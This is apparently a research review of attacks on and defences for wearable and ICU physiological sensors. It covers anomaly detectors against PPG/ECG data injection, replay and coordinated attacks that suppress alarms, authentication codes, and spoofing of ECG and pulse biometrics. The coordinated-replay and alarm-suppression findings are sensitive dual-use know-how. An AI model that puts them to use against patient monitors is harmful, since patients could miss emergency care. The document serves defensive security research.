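Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested six detectors that learn from normal data and a coherence check based on knowledge of the heart. Isolation Forest, the simplest of the six, splits the data at random values and treats a window as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. It uses 22 summary features, two of which measure how closely the ECG and PPG move together. The other five are neural networks that learn to reconstruct or predict a normal signal. The coherence check compares the heart rate in the ECG with the pulse rate in the PPG and examines the delay between each heartbeat and its pulse.

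The researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged 10% of normal windows in one group of recordings. They then applied each threshold to 100 other recordings with attacks on the PPG. "Sustained" attacks are all attacks except the brief spikes.

| Detector | Normal windows flagged | Replays caught | Sustained in-range attacks caught | Sustained out-of-range attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
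| Isolation Forest | 5.0% | 9.9% | 44.6% | 96.1% |
| OmniAnomaly | 10.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 88.7% |
| GDN | 8.2% | 18.0% | 42.0% | 94.5% |
| LSTM-AE | 7.0% | 16.5% | 50.6% | 97.2% |
| TranAD | 8.2% | 14.8% | 68.0% | 98.1% |
| USAD | 8.8% | 12.1% | 38.1% | 90.9% |
| Coherence check | 5.6% | 7.2% | 9.9% | 16.1% |

The learned detectors caught 89% to 98% of sustained out-of-range attacks, 38% to 68% of in-range ones and at most about 20% of replays. The replay figure overstates how well the detectors distinguish replays from normal data, because OmniAnomaly, which caught the most replays, also flagged more than 10% of normal windows.

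The way these detectors calculate their scores explains the pattern. A network that reconstructs its input gives each window the score

s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖²

where r(x) is the network's reconstruction and s is the squared distance between the two. The network has practised only on normal heartbeats, so it reconstructs them well and leaves a large error when a value is far out of range. A replay consists of real heartbeats, which the network can reconstruct as accurately as the current ones. The score does not depend on when the heart produced them.

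The same property can give a disconnected sensor a lower score than a working one, because a flat line is easy to reconstruct. When the researchers compared windows containing clear sensor faults with normal windows, the five neural networks had AUROCs between 0.35 and 0.45, worse than guessing. Some medical emergencies also had lower scores than normal windows, with an AUROC as low as 0.33 for dangerously slow heartbeats. An unusual state of the body does not necessarily produce a signal that is hard to reconstruct.

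### Coordinated attacks and coherence checks

An AUROC can be inflated if the altered and normal windows come from different patients or times. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins therefore also compared each altered window only with its own original. The ranges below cover the six learned detectors.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PPG only, all attacks | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| Both signals separately, all attacks | 0.78 to 0.89 |
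| Both signals in coordination, all attacks | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| PPG only, replay | 0.49 to 0.55 |
| Both signals in coordination, replay | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Both signals in coordination, change of heart rate | 0.49 to 0.54 |

An attacker who alters the PPG and a second signal separately is easier to catch than one who alters the PPG alone, because there are two disturbances to find. Access to the second signal helps the attacker evade detection only if the two signals stay consistent with each other. When they do, replayed signals and altered heart rates are almost indistinguishable from the originals.

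The coherence check also missed replays in the PPG alone, which is more surprising because the replayed signal should not have matched the genuine ECG. At 75 beats a minute, ten seconds contain about twelve heartbeats, and a two-second replay alters only two or three of them. The delay between heartbeat and pulse already varies, and software locates beats imperfectly, so the check can't distinguish such a small mismatch from noise. Replacing the beat-finding software with standard tools made little difference.

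A check between sensors can do much better under easier conditions. *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems* describes a method that compares an ECG with continuous blood pressure. The software plots three seconds of the two signals against each other, producing a pattern that depends on how the patient's blood pressure follows their heartbeat. It then compares this pattern with examples from the patient's own signals and examples that pair the patient's blood pressure with other people's ECGs.

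In tests on 33 people, the method detected 98.9% of the three-second stretches in which an unfamiliar person's ECG replaced the patient's, and 98.2% of those in which the replacement was an artificial ECG with the statistical properties of the patient's own.

The attack replaced all three seconds, which left much more false data to find than in the benchmark. The method also needs ten minutes of trustworthy recordings from each patient, and a new model when the patient's condition changes, which may happen within hours in intensive care. Most importantly, the study assumes that the attacker cannot alter the blood pressure readings and has no old recordings of the patient. Those assumptions exclude the coordinated replay, which was one of the hardest attacks to detect in the benchmark.

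### How an agreement rule gives one sensor a veto

False alarms give hospitals a strong reason to compare sensors, even without attackers. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins cite research in which up to 86% of intensive-care alarms were false. A monitor can reduce false alarms by sounding only when the ECG and PPG indicate the same problem.

The researchers compared two versions of such a monitor, one that uses the ECG alone and a fused one that requires the signals to agree. Both watch for a heart that has stopped, beats dangerously slowly or races. The ECG monitor sounded on 15% of normal windows from before the alarm, and the fused one on 3.7%. But requiring agreement also lowered the detection rate for true alarms, from 88% to 65% for stopped hearts and from 82% to 20% for racing ones, because beats are hardest to find in the PPG when the heart is fast.

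The agreement rule also has a security weakness. In logical notation it is

alarm = ECG alarm AND PPG alarm

The alarm sounds only when both signals indicate a problem, so an attacker has to falsify both to create a false alarm but only one to suppress a real alarm. The sensor meant to confirm alarms therefore gives the attacker another way to suppress them.

| Attack | ECG monitor: alarms created | ECG monitor: alarms suppressed | Fused monitor: alarms created | Fused monitor: alarms suppressed |
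|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, PPG only | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| Replay, ECG only | 6.0% | 36.0% | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| Out of range, ECG only | 40.7% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 39.6% |
| Coordinated replay | 5.7% | 32.4% | 0.7% | 47.9% |
| Coordinated change of heart rate | 7.5% | 19.0% | 3.1% | 23.9% |

An attacker who controls only the PPG cannot affect the ECG monitor, but can suppress the fused monitor's alarms. A two-second replay suppressed 38% of them, and the coordinated replay suppressed 48%. These percentages come from only 47 windows in which the fused monitor had originally sounded, so the exact values are uncertain. The researchers also tested their own monitors, not commercial products. However, in any monitor that requires two sensors to agree before it sounds, one falsified sensor can block an alarm.

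The hardest attacks to detect are not always the most harmful. Very short spikes also evaded the detectors, but they created at most 2.1% of alarms and suppressed between 2% and 17% of fused alarms. The rules for slow and racing hearts require five or seventeen beats in a row, so changing one beat seldom matters. Replays are both hard to detect and harmful, suppressing alarms about as often as the far more obvious out-of-range attacks.

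A designer could remove the veto by sounding the alarm when either sensor indicates a problem, but that would bring back the false alarms. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm in 15% of windows, both do so at once in about 2% of windows, and at least one does so in about 28%. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree would be a compromise, with false alarms in about 6% of windows under the same assumption. An attacker who controlled one sensor could then suppress an alarm only if one of the other two also missed the emergency.

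The monitor could instead try to identify the false signal and ignore it. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested a simple version that treats the signal with the higher anomaly score as false. It picked the correct signal in 95% of out-of-range attacks but only 54% of replays, where guessing would be right half the time. For replays, a safer response to disagreement might be a separate, quieter alert for a nurse to check the patient and the sensors. Loose sensors would also trigger this alert, so it would bring back some of the work that the agreement rule had saved.

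### Real emergencies labelled as attacks

Staff who respond to an alert need to know its cause, because an emergency calls for treatment, a fault for a new sensor and an attack for help from the security team. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins used labelled examples to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the three apart. Its F1 score was 0.97 for attacks, 0.67 for faults and 0.04 for emergencies. It recognised only two of the 92 emergency windows, labelling 71 as attacks and 19 as faults.

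Such a poor result can coexist with such a good one because the test contained 6,392 windows with attacks and only 92 with events. Imagine that the classifier caught every attack and made no mistakes except those 71. Its precision for attacks would be

6,392 / (6,392 + 71) ≈ 0.989

and its F1 score would be 0.99. A high score for attacks therefore shows almost nothing about what happens to a patient whose heart is failing.

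The imbalance also affected training. The remaining recordings contained 530 event windows and more than 33,000 attack windows, about 63 times as many. An attack usually distorts a normal heartbeat, and a failing heart also produces a distorted one. A classifier trained on so many more attacks than events may learn to treat distortion in general as a sign of attack. The researchers gave the rarer classes more weight to compensate, but this did not solve the problem.

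The researchers also tested other explanations. The attacks were in windows from before the alarm and the events in windows after it, so the classifier might have relied on a window's position relative to the alarm. When they inserted attacks after the alarm as well, the F1 score for events stayed between 0 and 0.02. Cutting the event recordings into more, heavily overlapping windows raised it to 0.22, or 0.27 without the extra weights. The additional examples helped, but they came from the same few patients, and data from new patients with a wider range of emergencies might help more.

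The consequences would be worse on a real ward, where emergencies are far more common than attacks. If there were 1,000 event windows for every attack window, and the classifier labelled 77% of events as attacks, as it did in the test, it would raise about 770 false warnings for each correct one. Someone who believed a false warning might call the security team while a patient was going into cardiac arrest.

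### Why other tests give higher scores

*DSTAN-Med* reports much better results for a neural network that detects false data injection. The network's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95 on two intensive-care datasets and on WESAD, the stress recordings from fifteen people. The network has two attention mechanisms, one that compares sensors and one that compares moments in time. Removing either reduced the share of attacks caught, so the design probably helps.

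Differences in the tests also affect the comparison. DSTAN-Med was trained on labelled attacks, while the benchmark's six detectors were trained only on normal data. DSTAN-Med's developers used the same procedure to generate the attacks for training and testing. That procedure altered only one channel at a time and never copied a stretch of an earlier recording. The paper treats a single false value or a frozen reading as equivalent to a replay, but a frozen signal is much easier to detect than a replayed recording of a real heartbeat.

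Three older detectors appear in both studies. TranAD had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 in the DSTAN-Med tests, but in the benchmark it had 0.78 for all attacks on the PPG and 0.49 for replays. LSTM-AE had 0.75 to 0.78 in the DSTAN-Med tests and 0.75 for all attacks on the PPG in the benchmark, but also 0.49 for replays. Isolation Forest had 0.65 to 0.68 in the DSTAN-Med tests and 0.83 overall in the benchmark, probably because it received summary features there instead of raw readings. A detector's score thus depends heavily on the attacks and on how researchers prepare the data. DSTAN-Med has no published result on coordinated replays.

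Its final step could make such replays harder to catch. After the network raises an alert, a plausibility filter cancels it if every reading is within a normal range for the body and none has changed too quickly. This removes false alarms, but a replayed recording of a real patient would generally meet both conditions, as would a slow drift within the normal range. The developers argue that an attacker would need to know the patient's current condition to deceive doctors while staying within these limits, but an attacker replaying a recording would not need to know it.

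The paper also reports that the system catches 88.4% of attacks without the filter and 88.6% with it, but a filter that only cancels alerts cannot increase the share of attacks caught. For the complete system on mixed attacks, the paper gives two figures, 84.3% in the text and 88.6% in the comparison of the system's components. These differences are small, but they make it harder to trust the claim that the filter does not reduce detection.

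The paper reports precision, the share of alerts that are right, instead of a false alarm rate. On the first intensive-care dataset, DSTAN-Med had a precision of 87.6% and caught 73.3% of the mildest attacks. What this means for false alarms depends on how many windows contained an attack. If 5% did, the false alarm rate was about 0.5%. But the paper describes a 5% chance of starting an attack at every time step, and each window has 15 steps. The chance that a window contains no attack is then at most

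0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so at least 54% of windows would contain one. At that share, the same precision implies a false alarm rate of about 12%. The difference matters far more to a hospital than a few points of AUROC.

The dataset can also produce a misleading score. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins examined WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a public dataset that combines network traffic with vital signs recorded during simulated attacks. A classifier using all the dataset's columns detected every attack and had a perfect F1 score. When the researchers removed the columns that identify devices on the network, along with some technical flags in the traffic, the classifier detected only 49% of attacks.

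This is called data leakage, which means that the data contain a clue to the answer that would be unavailable or unreliable in real use. One column, the hardware address of the sending device, accounted for 59% of the classifier's total reliance on features. The classifier could largely recognise which machine had sent the data, without learning how false vital signs differ from true ones. The address would not be a reliable clue in another hospital, where an attacker would use a different machine.

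Even a column that counts packets could reveal attacks, because the whole dataset came from one session, which the researchers divided at random for training and testing. The count indicated when a packet was recorded, and therefore whether an attack was under way. With only the vital signs, the classifier detected 65% of attacks, and its average F1 score across attacks and normal data was 0.73. This result makes near-perfect scores on this dataset suspicious, but it does not prove that any particular study is wrong, because Ugwuabonyi and Perkins did not reproduce the exact methods of earlier studies.

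Their own benchmark has a smaller weakness of this kind. No recording appears in both the training and test sets, but the original data do not identify patients, so different recordings from the same person could appear in both. Training on a patient's other recordings would normally make detection easier, so the results for new patients could be even worse.

### How many flags a ward would get

A detector that checks a patient every five seconds, as in the benchmark, makes 17,280 checks a day. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the daily number of false flags per patient is

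0.05 × 86,400 / 5 = 864

That is one false flag every 100 seconds. If a nurse spent one minute on each, a single patient's flags would take more than 14 hours of work a day. A ward with 20 patients would get 12 false flags a minute.

The number of separate interruptions would be smaller, because neighbouring windows overlap and one disturbance can trigger several flags. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, the benchmark's learned detectors flagged only 1.5% to 3.9% of clean windows in new recordings, or about 260 to 670 a day. But sensor faults would add more flags. At an actual false alarm rate of 5% on normal windows, Isolation Forest flagged 29% of windows with clear faults, and patients who move or lose a sensor produce many such windows.

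The check between ECG and blood pressure has the same problem despite its high detection rate. It wrongly flagged 3.78% of genuine three-second stretches, or about 1,090 a day if it ran continuously. The researchers argue that a few false alarms are better than a missed attack, which would be reasonable if there were only a few, but staff who receive a thousand a day will probably stop responding. *DSTAN-Med* describes attackers who deliberately trigger false alerts to wear down clinicians' trust, and a badly adjusted detector could have the same effect without an attack.

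Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes and the detector flags all 120 windows in that time. At a 5% false alarm rate, those correct flags would make up about 12% of all flags that day. On days without an attack, every flag would be a false alarm.

A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Limiting false flags to one per patient per day would require a false alarm rate of about 0.006%, far below the rates in these tests. Detection of in-range attacks was already poor at 10%. Some thresholds also give unstable results. When the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 score, USAD flagged 60% of normal windows on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs. A hospital could therefore get a very different number of alerts after retraining the same software.

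Requiring three flags in a row looks more promising. If errors were independent, the expected number of false alerts would fall to

17,280 × 0.05³ ≈ 2

a day. They are not independent, because consecutive windows share half their data and a loose sensor can stay loose for an hour. The rule would also miss brief attacks. It would help against a long drift, which affects many windows, but a longer coordinated replay might be even harder to detect than the short ones in the benchmark. Once the old recording fills whole windows, they no longer contain a join between old and new data.

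Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that catching coordinated attacks probably requires information beyond the waveform, such as longer-term context, evidence from the network or cryptographic proof that the data are current. Until monitors have this, a hospital could limit the burden by running the detector only when an alarm sounds or before a major treatment decision. That would help staff question a false alarm, but a suppressed alarm would never trigger the check. Nurses who regularly compare the screen with the patient could catch a replay that no detector in the benchmark would reliably flag, but they could miss a cardiac arrest between visits.

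## Authenticating the device, the data and the wearer

Cryptography can expose the replays that anomaly detectors miss, because it tests which device produced the data and when, whatever the heartbeats look like.

A clinic that receives a patient's pulse over a network needs to know which device sent it, whether the data are unaltered and current, and who was wearing the sensor. Confirming one of these does not confirm the others. The patient's own watch may send unaltered data while the patient's brother is wearing it. The patient may be wearing the watch while someone on the network changes the readings. A stranger's device may send a genuine recording of the patient from last month.

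In *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, a survey of hardware security, Karimian (2026) similarly separates trust in the person, trust in the device and permission for the function the device performs, and warns that these can fail together.

### How a message authentication code works

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short number that travels with a message and depends on both the message and a secret key. A watch could calculate it like this:

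tag = MAC(key, device identity, counter, samples)

The watch and the clinic's server share the key. The watch numbers each packet and computes a tag by applying the MAC function to the key, the watch's identity, the packet number and the samples. It sends the tag and all of these inputs except the key. The server looks up the key for that watch and repeats the calculation. It accepts the packet only if the two tags match and the packet number is higher than the last one it accepted.

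Suppose packet 5001 from watch 17 contains the heart rates 72, 74 and 73 and the authentication tag 9C41. An attacker on the network changes 74 to 174. The server then calculates a different tag from the altered data, so it rejects the packet. The attacker cannot calculate the right tag without the secret key. Real tags are much longer, and a random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

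An hour later the attacker tries again with the original packet 5001. Its tag is correct, but the server has already accepted packet 8600 and rejects anything with a lower number. If the attacker renumbers the old packet as 8601, the server still rejects it, because the tag was calculated using the original number and no longer matches.

A message authentication code (MAC) protects a watch's sensor data only once the watch has calculated the tag. If someone holds an artificial pulse against the sensor, the watch measures it, adds the next packet number and calculates a correct tag with the real key. The packet correctly passes every check, because the watch did just send those samples and nobody has changed them since.

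### Freshness, lost packets and battery life

A counter proves the order of the packets but not their age. An attacker who blocks the radio link and records packet 8601 can deliver it an hour later if no later packet has reached the server. To prevent this, the watch can include the time in the tag, or the server can send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, that the watch must include in its next tag. A packet recorded before the server chose the nonce cannot contain it.

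Radio links also lose packets without any attacker. If the server accepted only 5002 after 5001, one lost packet would stop the monitoring. It should accept any higher number and treat the gap as missing data. The MAC cannot show whether a jammer or the wearer's body caused the gap, so a long gap needs a separate alert. The watch must also keep its counter value when the battery runs out. If both sides started again from 1 with the same key, old packets would become valid again.

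Computing a message authentication code (MAC) uses little energy. In *Know Me by My Pulse*, Shao and colleagues used a wristband that takes 25 samples a second through each of four light channels. At two bytes a sample, that is 200 bytes a second, or 13 blocks for AES, a standard cipher that engineers can use to build a MAC. If a small processor needs 2,000 cycles for each block and runs at 64 million cycles a second, this takes about 0.04% of its time. The light sensor uses more power, 41.9 milliwatts in their measurements.

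Sending the tag uses more energy than calculating it. A 16-byte tag and a 4-byte counter add 10% to a packet that holds one second of these data, but 1% to one that holds ten seconds. Longer packets therefore save energy, but they delay alarms and increase the data lost when a packet goes missing.

### Protecting the key

An attacker who copies the key can produce valid tags for fake heartbeat data. Bagley and colleagues warn that someone with temporary physical access to a device may be able to read its keys or overwrite its software without leaving obvious traces. A manufacturer can make this harder by keeping the key in a separate secure chip that calculates the tags itself and never releases the key. Every device should have its own key, so that extracting the key from one does not compromise the others.

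Some chips use a physical unclonable function, which derives the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the chip. According to Bagley and colleagues, nobody then has to record the key during production. But, as Karimian explains, the chip's responses vary with temperature, voltage and age. The chip therefore needs error correction, and the data stored for this can leak information about the key.

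An attacker can extract even a well-protected key, because a chip's power use and radio emissions vary with the data it processes. Bagley and colleagues cite researchers who recovered keys from several metres away by measuring radio emissions. But an attacker who controls the watch's main software does not need the key, because the software can send false samples to the secure chip, which will tag them. This matters most when the attacker is the wearer, such as the insurance applicant who wants to submit an old ECG as a new one. The watch should refuse software that the manufacturer has not signed, and the sensor should connect as directly as possible to the chip that calculates the tags.

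Some older sensors cannot store a key securely. For body-worn devices, *PHY-IDS* (Yan, Hylamia and colleagues) proposes checking the strength of the radio signal, which fluctuates as the wearer moves. A transmitter elsewhere produces a different pattern. The check was 99.8% accurate against attackers who knew nothing about it, but 81.0% against the best-informed ones. A message authentication code does not become weaker when the attacker knows how it works, so signal strength is a poor substitute on devices that can store a key securely.

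### Logging in with an ECG

None of this identifies the wearer. One idea is to use the heartbeat as a credential, because many researchers once thought an ECG was impossible to clone. To unlock the Nymi Band, a commercial wristband, the owner put it on and touched an electrode with the other hand, and a phone app compared the heartbeats with a stored template. The band then stayed unlocked until someone opened the clasp. While unlocked, it could log the owner in to a computer by answering a cryptographic challenge with a shared key.

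In *Broken Hearted*, Eberz, Patané and colleagues (2017) tested false ECG signals on the Nymi Band, a wristband that authenticates its wearer by ECG, in two sets of experiments with recordings from 41 people. The attack succeeded 81% of the time with recordings made on the band itself. With recordings from other devices, including a medical monitor, the rate fell to 43%, because the same heart produces a differently shaped ECG on each device. Software that adjusted these recordings to resemble the band's own raised the rate to 62%. An attacker could therefore use an ECG from a clinic's files to log in as the patient on a different device.

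The attack left the band's cryptography intact. Once unlocked by a false ECG, the band would have answered every challenge correctly with its real key. The manufacturer had claimed in a white paper that nobody knew how to falsify an ECG and present it to a recognition system.

The attacker also needed the band and the owner's phone, which a partner or colleague might have, so a stranger's chance of getting in would be lower than 62%. Anyone who guessed the backup password could skip the ECG check.

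Another 2017 study, *On the vulnerability of ECG verification*, reports even higher success rates. Its software converts anybody's ECG into one that resembles the target's. When the attacker had plenty of time, the converted ECG passed in 97% of attempts against systems that analyse the whole waveform and 94% against those that measure landmarks such as the height of each peak. Converting the signal live reduced the first rate by about 6% and barely changed the second.

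Many later researchers turned to the pulse, which a watch can measure continuously without the wearer touching anything. But a pulse can also be faked. FakePPG's artificial pulses passed as the chosen person's within ten attempts in 91% of cases.

### Matching a ring to a face

*PPG as a Bridge* avoids stored templates and is designed for rings, earphones, glasses and wristbands, which have no room for a keypad or a face camera. When the owner unlocks their phone by face recognition, the phone's camera keeps filming for several more seconds. Skin colour changes slightly with each heartbeat, so software can extract a pulse from the video. The software then compares six seconds of this pulse with six seconds of the pulse recorded by the ring. If they match, the ring must be on the person the phone has just recognised.

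The main experiment had 33 participants aged 18 to 30, none with diagnosed heart disease. The researchers trained the classifier on 32 of them and tested it on the remaining one. The equal error rate, measured at the setting where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects owners, was 5.1% for people sitting and 7.8% for people standing.

A 5% error rate is high for a lock that a thief can try many times. Suppose a thief wears the stolen ring near its owner, who keeps unlocking their phone. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, the thief would have a better than even chance within 14 attempts:

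1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The paper acknowledges that this level of accuracy may be insufficient for security-critical uses.

A smaller trial tested the system live with 14 people, who tried to unlock the experimenter's devices while the experimenter used the phone. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of owners accepted and the share of strangers rejected, was 97.7%. In a third experiment, ten people used the phone in different lighting and at different distances, which barely affected accuracy. However, the system discards poor recordings before judging them, and only 67% of the video recordings were good enough to use when people held the phone at arm's length and moved their heads.

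The evidence on replay attacks is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers did not feed a recording into a device. Instead, they paired each person's video pulse with wearable data from another moment, as if a thief were replaying them. With recordings 60 seconds out of step, balanced accuracy fell from 95.5% to 70.4% for people sitting. The paper concludes that replays are ineffective, but it does not give the share that the system accepted. The old recordings took the place of the owner's in this test, so if the system still rejected 95% of strangers,

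replays accepted ≤ 2 × 70.4% − 95% ≈ 46%

The limit holds because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest balanced accuracy. The true share could be much lower, but a figure of 70.4% is consistent with many successful replays. If old recordings had resembled the owner no more than a stranger's pulse does, the figure would have been close to 50%.

The study did not test an artificial pulse. It also assumes that the camera sees a true pulse, but an attacker may be able to change what the camera sees. Speth (2022), in *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, created false pulses in face video by editing the video and by shining hard-to-notice lights close to the face. The lights could also make a 3D-printed mask appear to have a pulse.

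### Recognising the wearer all day

Shao and colleagues' system continuously checks whether a watch is still on its owner. A neural network learns the shape of the owner's pulse and decides every two seconds, using the last four seconds of data, whether the owner is still wearing the watch. The main dataset came from 26 volunteers with an average age of 23, who rested, walked, talked and did other daily tasks.

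The false acceptance rate was 0.48%, the false rejection rate 11.77% and the equal error rate 2.76%. The first figure depends heavily on the size of the group. The network had to assign each stretch of data to one of the 26 people, and it chose the wrong person 11.89% of the time. Each mistake counts as a false acceptance for only one of the 25 others, so the average rate is

0.1189 / 25 ≈ 0.0048

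which is exactly the published 0.48%. With six people and the same accuracy, it would have been 2.4%. The figure therefore says little about how well the watch would reject a stranger.

A live trial with 20 owners is better evidence of how well the system rejects strangers. Each owner recorded about 55 minutes of data, and training a personal model took another 49 minutes. For each owner, two people whose data the model had never seen then wore the watch for two and a half minutes each. Apart from a warm-up period, the system rejected them in all 40 sessions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if strangers got in 7% of the time, 40 independent sessions would all end in rejection about one time in 18.

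False rejections would annoy owners more often. At 1,800 decisions an hour, a rate of 11.77% means about 210 wrong rejections. The system reduces these by taking the majority of five decisions. If the errors were independent, about 24 wrong rejections an hour would remain, but a loose strap or running can cause several errors in a row.

Accuracy also fell outside the laboratory. After one person had trained the system for ten days, it recognised them 80.7% of the time over 18 waking hours of wearing the watch on an ordinary day that included driving and exercise. The main test may also have overstated accuracy, because neighbouring stretches of data overlapped by half and the paper does not mention keeping them apart when dividing the data for training and testing.

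| | *PPG as a Bridge* | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the system checks | Whether two devices record the same pulse now | Whether the pulse has the owner's usual shape |
| Participants | 33, plus trials with 10 and 14 | 26, plus a live trial with 20 owners |
| Equal error rate | 5.1% sitting, 7.8% standing | 2.8% |
| Attacks tested | Another person wears the device; simulated replay | Another person wears the device |
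| Attacks not tested | Artificial pulse | Artificial pulse; replay |

Shao and colleagues argue that imitating the pulse in all four light channels would require something like an artificial arm. FakePPG did so without one, though it could not control red and infrared light separately. Shao and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, randomly changing the colour or brightness of the sensor's light and checking the pulse against the tiny wrist movements each heartbeat causes.

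Both systems may work worst when a patient is ill. A new rhythm disorder changes the pulse, and *PPG as a Bridge* included nobody who had known heart disease or had just exercised. A monitor that discarded data after a failed identity check could therefore miss the start of an emergency. It would be safer to keep the data, mark the wearer as unconfirmed and let the alarm sound.

### Using heartbeat timing as a shared secret

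Two sensors on the same body can also authenticate each other without a stored template or a factory-set key. *Heart-to-Heart (H2H)* (Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar, 2013) presents such a method for pacemakers and other implants. Paramedics may need to adjust an unconscious patient's implant immediately and cannot wait for a password from a hospital abroad. The implant therefore gives access to any instrument touching the patient, on the reasoning that someone who can touch a patient can already harm or help them.

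The implant and the instrument each record an ECG at the same time and measure the gaps between heartbeats. They write each gap as an eight-bit number and keep only the last four bits, because the first four mostly reflect the general heart rate, which an attacker could guess. The last four depend on small, irregular changes from beat to beat, and Rostami and colleagues found them effectively random in ECG recordings from several hundred people.

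The two measurements do not always agree. The error rates for the four bits from each heartbeat were 0.9%, 1.8%, 3.9% and 8.0%, so all four match for about 86% of heartbeats. Over 15 heartbeats, the chance of a perfect match is about 10% (0.86¹⁵), so requiring one would lock out most paramedics.

Heart-to-Heart instead adds up the evidence from every bit:

score = Σ log₂[ P(result, same heart) / P(result, guess) ]

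A guessed bit is right half the time, so a disagreement in the most reliable bit gives a ratio of 0.009/0.5 and lowers the score by 5.8. A disagreement in the least reliable bit lowers it by only 2.6, because honest devices disagree there more often. Agreement on either bit adds between 0.9 and 1. With 15 seconds of data, Rostami and colleagues calculated a false acceptance rate of about one in 370 million and a false rejection rate of one in 10,000.

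The devices use the heartbeat bits as a one-time password, not as the encryption key, within a protocol that also uses ordinary encryption to resist an attacker who intercepts, changes or replays messages. The implant must do little computation because replacing its battery requires surgery. It performs a type of public-key encryption that needs little computation, along with a few shorter calculations. The researchers ran these operations on a small processor of the kind that implants could use.

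The researchers had no readings from implants and used ECG signals from limb electrodes instead. The laboratory's page for the paper by Rostami and colleagues also refers to an erratum. The design deliberately removes the lock when the ECG goes flat or loses its normal variation, because a delay would then be more dangerous than an attack. Anyone who could make the implant register a flat signal could therefore also gain access.

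### Reading a heartbeat from a distance

Heart-to-Heart assumes that nobody can measure the gaps between heartbeats without touching the patient. In *An Evaluation of ECG use in Cryptography for Implantable Medical Devices*, Rushanan, Foo Kune and colleagues identify this as one of two assumptions behind such protocols. The other is that the gaps are random. A camera that can extract a pulse from a face puts the first assumption in doubt, so *Electrical Heart Signals can be Monitored from the Moon* compares heartbeat timing from face video with timing from contact sensors.

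In 2013, Rostami and colleagues tested one well-known video method and found that it revealed no statistically significant information about their secret bits. Cameras and software have since improved. Seepers, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested newer methods in *Attacks on heartbeat-based security using remote photoplethysmography*. They found that a camera measured the pulse about as accurately as a PPG sensor on the skin, which makes it a serious threat to systems that accept secrets derived from PPG. The camera could not accurately reproduce secrets derived from the heart's electrical signal.

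The difference probably comes from what each sensor measures. An ECG has a sharp spike that is easy to time, whereas the pulse in the face rises gradually and arrives after a delay that varies from beat to beat. If the eight-bit number covers gaps of up to two seconds, each step is about 8 milliseconds. An error of 30 milliseconds would then scramble most of the last four bits but hardly affect a heart rate reading.

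Most consumer watches rely on PPG, so they are vulnerable according to this result. *PPG as a Bridge* gives further evidence of the risk, although it presents its method as a convenience. An ordinary phone camera captured enough of the pulse to match it to a wearable with 95.5% balanced accuracy. Another camera filming the owner's face can do the same.

How long an attacker has to recover the heartbeat data depends on how the system uses it. In Heart-to-Heart, the bits derived from the heartbeat are useful only during the login, so a camera would have to read them almost immediately. If two devices derived their encryption key directly from the pulse, an attacker could record the radio traffic and the person's face, then work out the key days later.

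The camera results do not show whether radar can recover a secret from heartbeat timing, because radar measures chest movement instead of skin colour. The Yeshiva experiment showed that a radar recording can be good enough to imitate someone's vital signs. Recovering the secret is harder, because the attacker must measure each gap between heartbeats to within a few milliseconds. Neither Rostami's team nor Seepers and colleagues report testing this with radar.

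### When a heartbeat leaks

People can change a leaked password, but they can't change their heartbeat pattern if it leaks. Eberz and colleagues point out that a stored ECG remains useful to an attacker indefinitely if the recording is good enough. Clinics, fitness apps and research datasets may hold copies, and removing the names may not prevent identification. Bagley and colleagues cite work that identified people with high accuracy from supposedly anonymous ECG recordings.

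Encryption may protect physiological recordings only for a time. Bagley and colleagues describe attackers who collect encrypted data now in the hope that a future quantum computer will break some of today's encryption. A password stolen this way would probably be out of date by then, but the shape of a person's heartbeat might still identify them.

Template protection offers a partial remedy. The system does not store the heartbeat features themselves. It stores a transformed version that depends on a replaceable number:

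stored template = P(heartbeat features, replaceable number)

If the database leaks, the operator changes the number and creates new templates. According to Karimian, such a scheme should make it impossible to recover the original features, to link one person's templates across services, or to keep using a template after it has been replaced. The standard ISO/IEC 24745 also covers renewal. But the new template still matches the same person's ECG, so an attacker who has the ECG itself, and not just the old template, can present it again.

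Systems that compare live heartbeats have less to revoke. Heartbeat timings recorded last week are useless against Heart-to-Heart, and *PPG as a Bridge* stores no pulse template, although its replay result leaves some doubt about whether it resists recent recordings. Revocation is the greatest problem for systems that recognise the stable shape of a heartbeat, such as the Nymi Band and Shao and colleagues' watch.

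Such systems can still make a stolen heartbeat insufficient by combining it with something replaceable. Karimian describes a key derived from four ingredients:

K = KDF(B, R, N, ID)

A key derivation function (KDF) computes a key from bits measured from the body (B), the response of one particular chip (R), a nonce (N) and the application's identifier (ID). Changing any of these inputs changes the key, so a person whose heartbeat data has leaked can enrol a new device and make the old key useless. However, the bits from the body must be identical each time, so the scheme needs error correction and is harder to build than an ordinary pulse login.

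Combining the watch's key with a check of the wearer's pulse fails against a thief who has both the watch and a recording of its owner's pulse. The owner then needs a passcode that the thief does not know and a way to cancel the watch's key from another device.

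## Testing and regulation before safety-critical use

A sensor can harm people even when the right device sends unaltered data from the right person. Abbott (2025) announced in November that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar, gave readings that were too low. The company traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors for the US. About half of these had already been used or had expired.

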